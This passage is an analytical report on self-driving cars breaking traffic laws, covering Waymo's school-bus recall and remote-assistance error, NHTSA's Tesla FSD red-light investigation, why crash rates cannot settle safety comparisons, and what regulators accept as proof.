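Waymo didn't say in its explanation whether the two duties are hand-written rules, learned behaviour or a mixture, and it didn't mention the validation layer. If that layer was already running in these cars, it let through trajectories that broke a well-known traffic law.

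The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Violations continued, however. CBT News reported that Texas officials had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, and that the Austin school district had recorded another on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update.

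A case in January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction and stopped. The bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

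Here the car seems to have had the right rule and the right ranking, and to have driven on because a person gave it false information. A detector error would have had the same effect. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the car needed to ask, or include the probability its perception system had assigned to the signals being active. If the cameras had given strong evidence of flashing lights, Waymo could have required more than a one-word answer to override it.

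Another Waymo recall involved a situation like the flooded crossing in the discussion of default rules. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but still not stop. By that description, the fault was in how the cars responded after detecting the flooding.

### Tesla cars and red lights

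When NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in October 2025, it had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports were of cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of these cars appear to have stopped completely before entering. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

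More than one cause could explain these facts. A car that stops and then drives off on red may have recognised the light and decided to go anyway, or it may have mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own. Repeated failures at one junction could come from an unusual signal layout or an error in the map. Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect and display the right signal, which suggests a perception error in those cases.

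*288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, reports that investigators inferred from the cars' full stops that the decision stage might be at fault. The document opening NHTSA's investigation contains no such finding.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for data that could separate the causes. For each crash, it wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include the signal that the software perceived, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. For a car that ran a red light, the answers would point to different faults:

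| Signal in the software's record | Planned response | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Drive | Perception |
| Green, but for another lane | Drive | Matching signals to lanes, from the map or the cameras |
| Red | Drive | Planning |
| Red | Stay stopped | Control |

Even a clear answer of "planning" might not explain much if the planner is learned, because engineers would have no written rule to inspect.

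By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In September 2026, according to 新浪网, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation, and had not led to a recall.

A separate investigation into how FSD performs in reduced visibility is more clearly about perception. NHTSA had recorded nine incidents, including one death, when it upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis. According to the article on Sina, the concern is that the software failed to detect in time that glare, fog or dust was blocking the cameras' view.

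*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) does not establish the cause of the fatal crash it covers, which happened in New Jersey. The Tesla had its driver assistance engaged, but it is unclear whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. NHTSA's letter describes "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" as a feature related to FSD, so a car on Autopilot might not have had a function for stopping at stop signs.

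The other concerns Tesla's driverless taxis. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition supported by three videos. NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes, and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. A car could speed in a school zone because its map lacked the zone, its cameras missed a sign, or its planner kept up with the traffic around it.

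### Why crash rates can't settle the comparison

Comparing the companies' crash rates doesn't show which decision-making design is safer, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, operating areas and supervision. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has a driver who prevents some of the software's mistakes, so its crash rate measures the software and driver together.

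Two equally safe fleets can have very different crash rates if they drive on different mixes of roads. Suppose both have 0.1 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1 per million in cities. If one does 90% of its driving on motorways, it has 0.19 crashes per million miles overall. If the other does 90% in cities, it has 0.91, nearly five times as many. Critics make this objection to Tesla's published figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, because drivers use FSD largely on simpler roads such as motorways.

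Serious crashes are also so rare that measuring how often they happen takes a great deal of driving. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put human driving at one fatality every 1 to 10 million hours, and say developers often aim for a rate about ten times lower. If failures happen at random, on average once every $N$ hours, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-T/N}$. This falls to 5% when $T \approx 3N$, so showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. Waymo's 200 million miles amount to 10 million hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour.

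Those miles also cover many versions of the software. One release introduced the school-bus fault and another removed it less than three months later, so miles driven before August 2025 give no information about it. The fault caused no collisions, so it would not have shown up in a crash rate.

An average crash rate can also hide who bears the risk. Few people would accept a car that had fewer crashes than human drivers overall if most of its crashes involved pedestrians in high-visibility vests, an example Topan and colleagues take from the safety researcher Philip Koopman.

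Even the size of a fleet can be uncertain. NHTSA estimates that Tesla has about 1,000 Robotaxis, but Lambert points out that volunteers tracking the service in June 2026 had counted only a few dozen active cars, and suggests the agency's figure may include registered vehicles that aren't yet carrying passengers.

A company could get better evidence about the rules themselves by counting how often its validation layer or arbiter rejected a learned plan, then simulating what would have happened if the car had followed that plan. This would compare the same car on the same road with and without the check.

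### What regulators accept as proof

In these US cases, regulators demanded proof after the cars were on the road. NHTSA can treat repeated traffic violations as a possible safety defect, require a company to hand over data, and open a process that may end in a recall. A company that doesn't answer fully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

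In its letter to Tesla, the agency asks for all relevant tests and simulations, every related software change, and an account of how consistently FSD obeys the laws in question. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of red lights run per million miles. For a level 2 system, much of the inquiry concerns whether the car warned the driver and whether an attentive driver had time to intervene. A driver who has just watched the car stop at a red light has little reason to expect it to move off while the light is still red.

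Developers also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Industry standards such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600 provide the framework. Topan and colleagues give sample targets, including no more than one unnecessary emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours. These targets cover braking, collisions and perception errors, but not traffic law. A developer could write a target for red-light violations in the same form. To support a target of no more than one violation in 20,000 hours, the developer would need about 60,000 hours of driving without a violation, with a realistic share of junctions.

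International rules are still changing. Fujita expects UN Regulation 185 to take effect in 2027 and recommends that Japanese companies use it when evaluating and operating automated cars. The EU's existing rule on hidden pedestrians doesn't set a safe speed, so the developer has to choose one before anyone can test whether the car complies.
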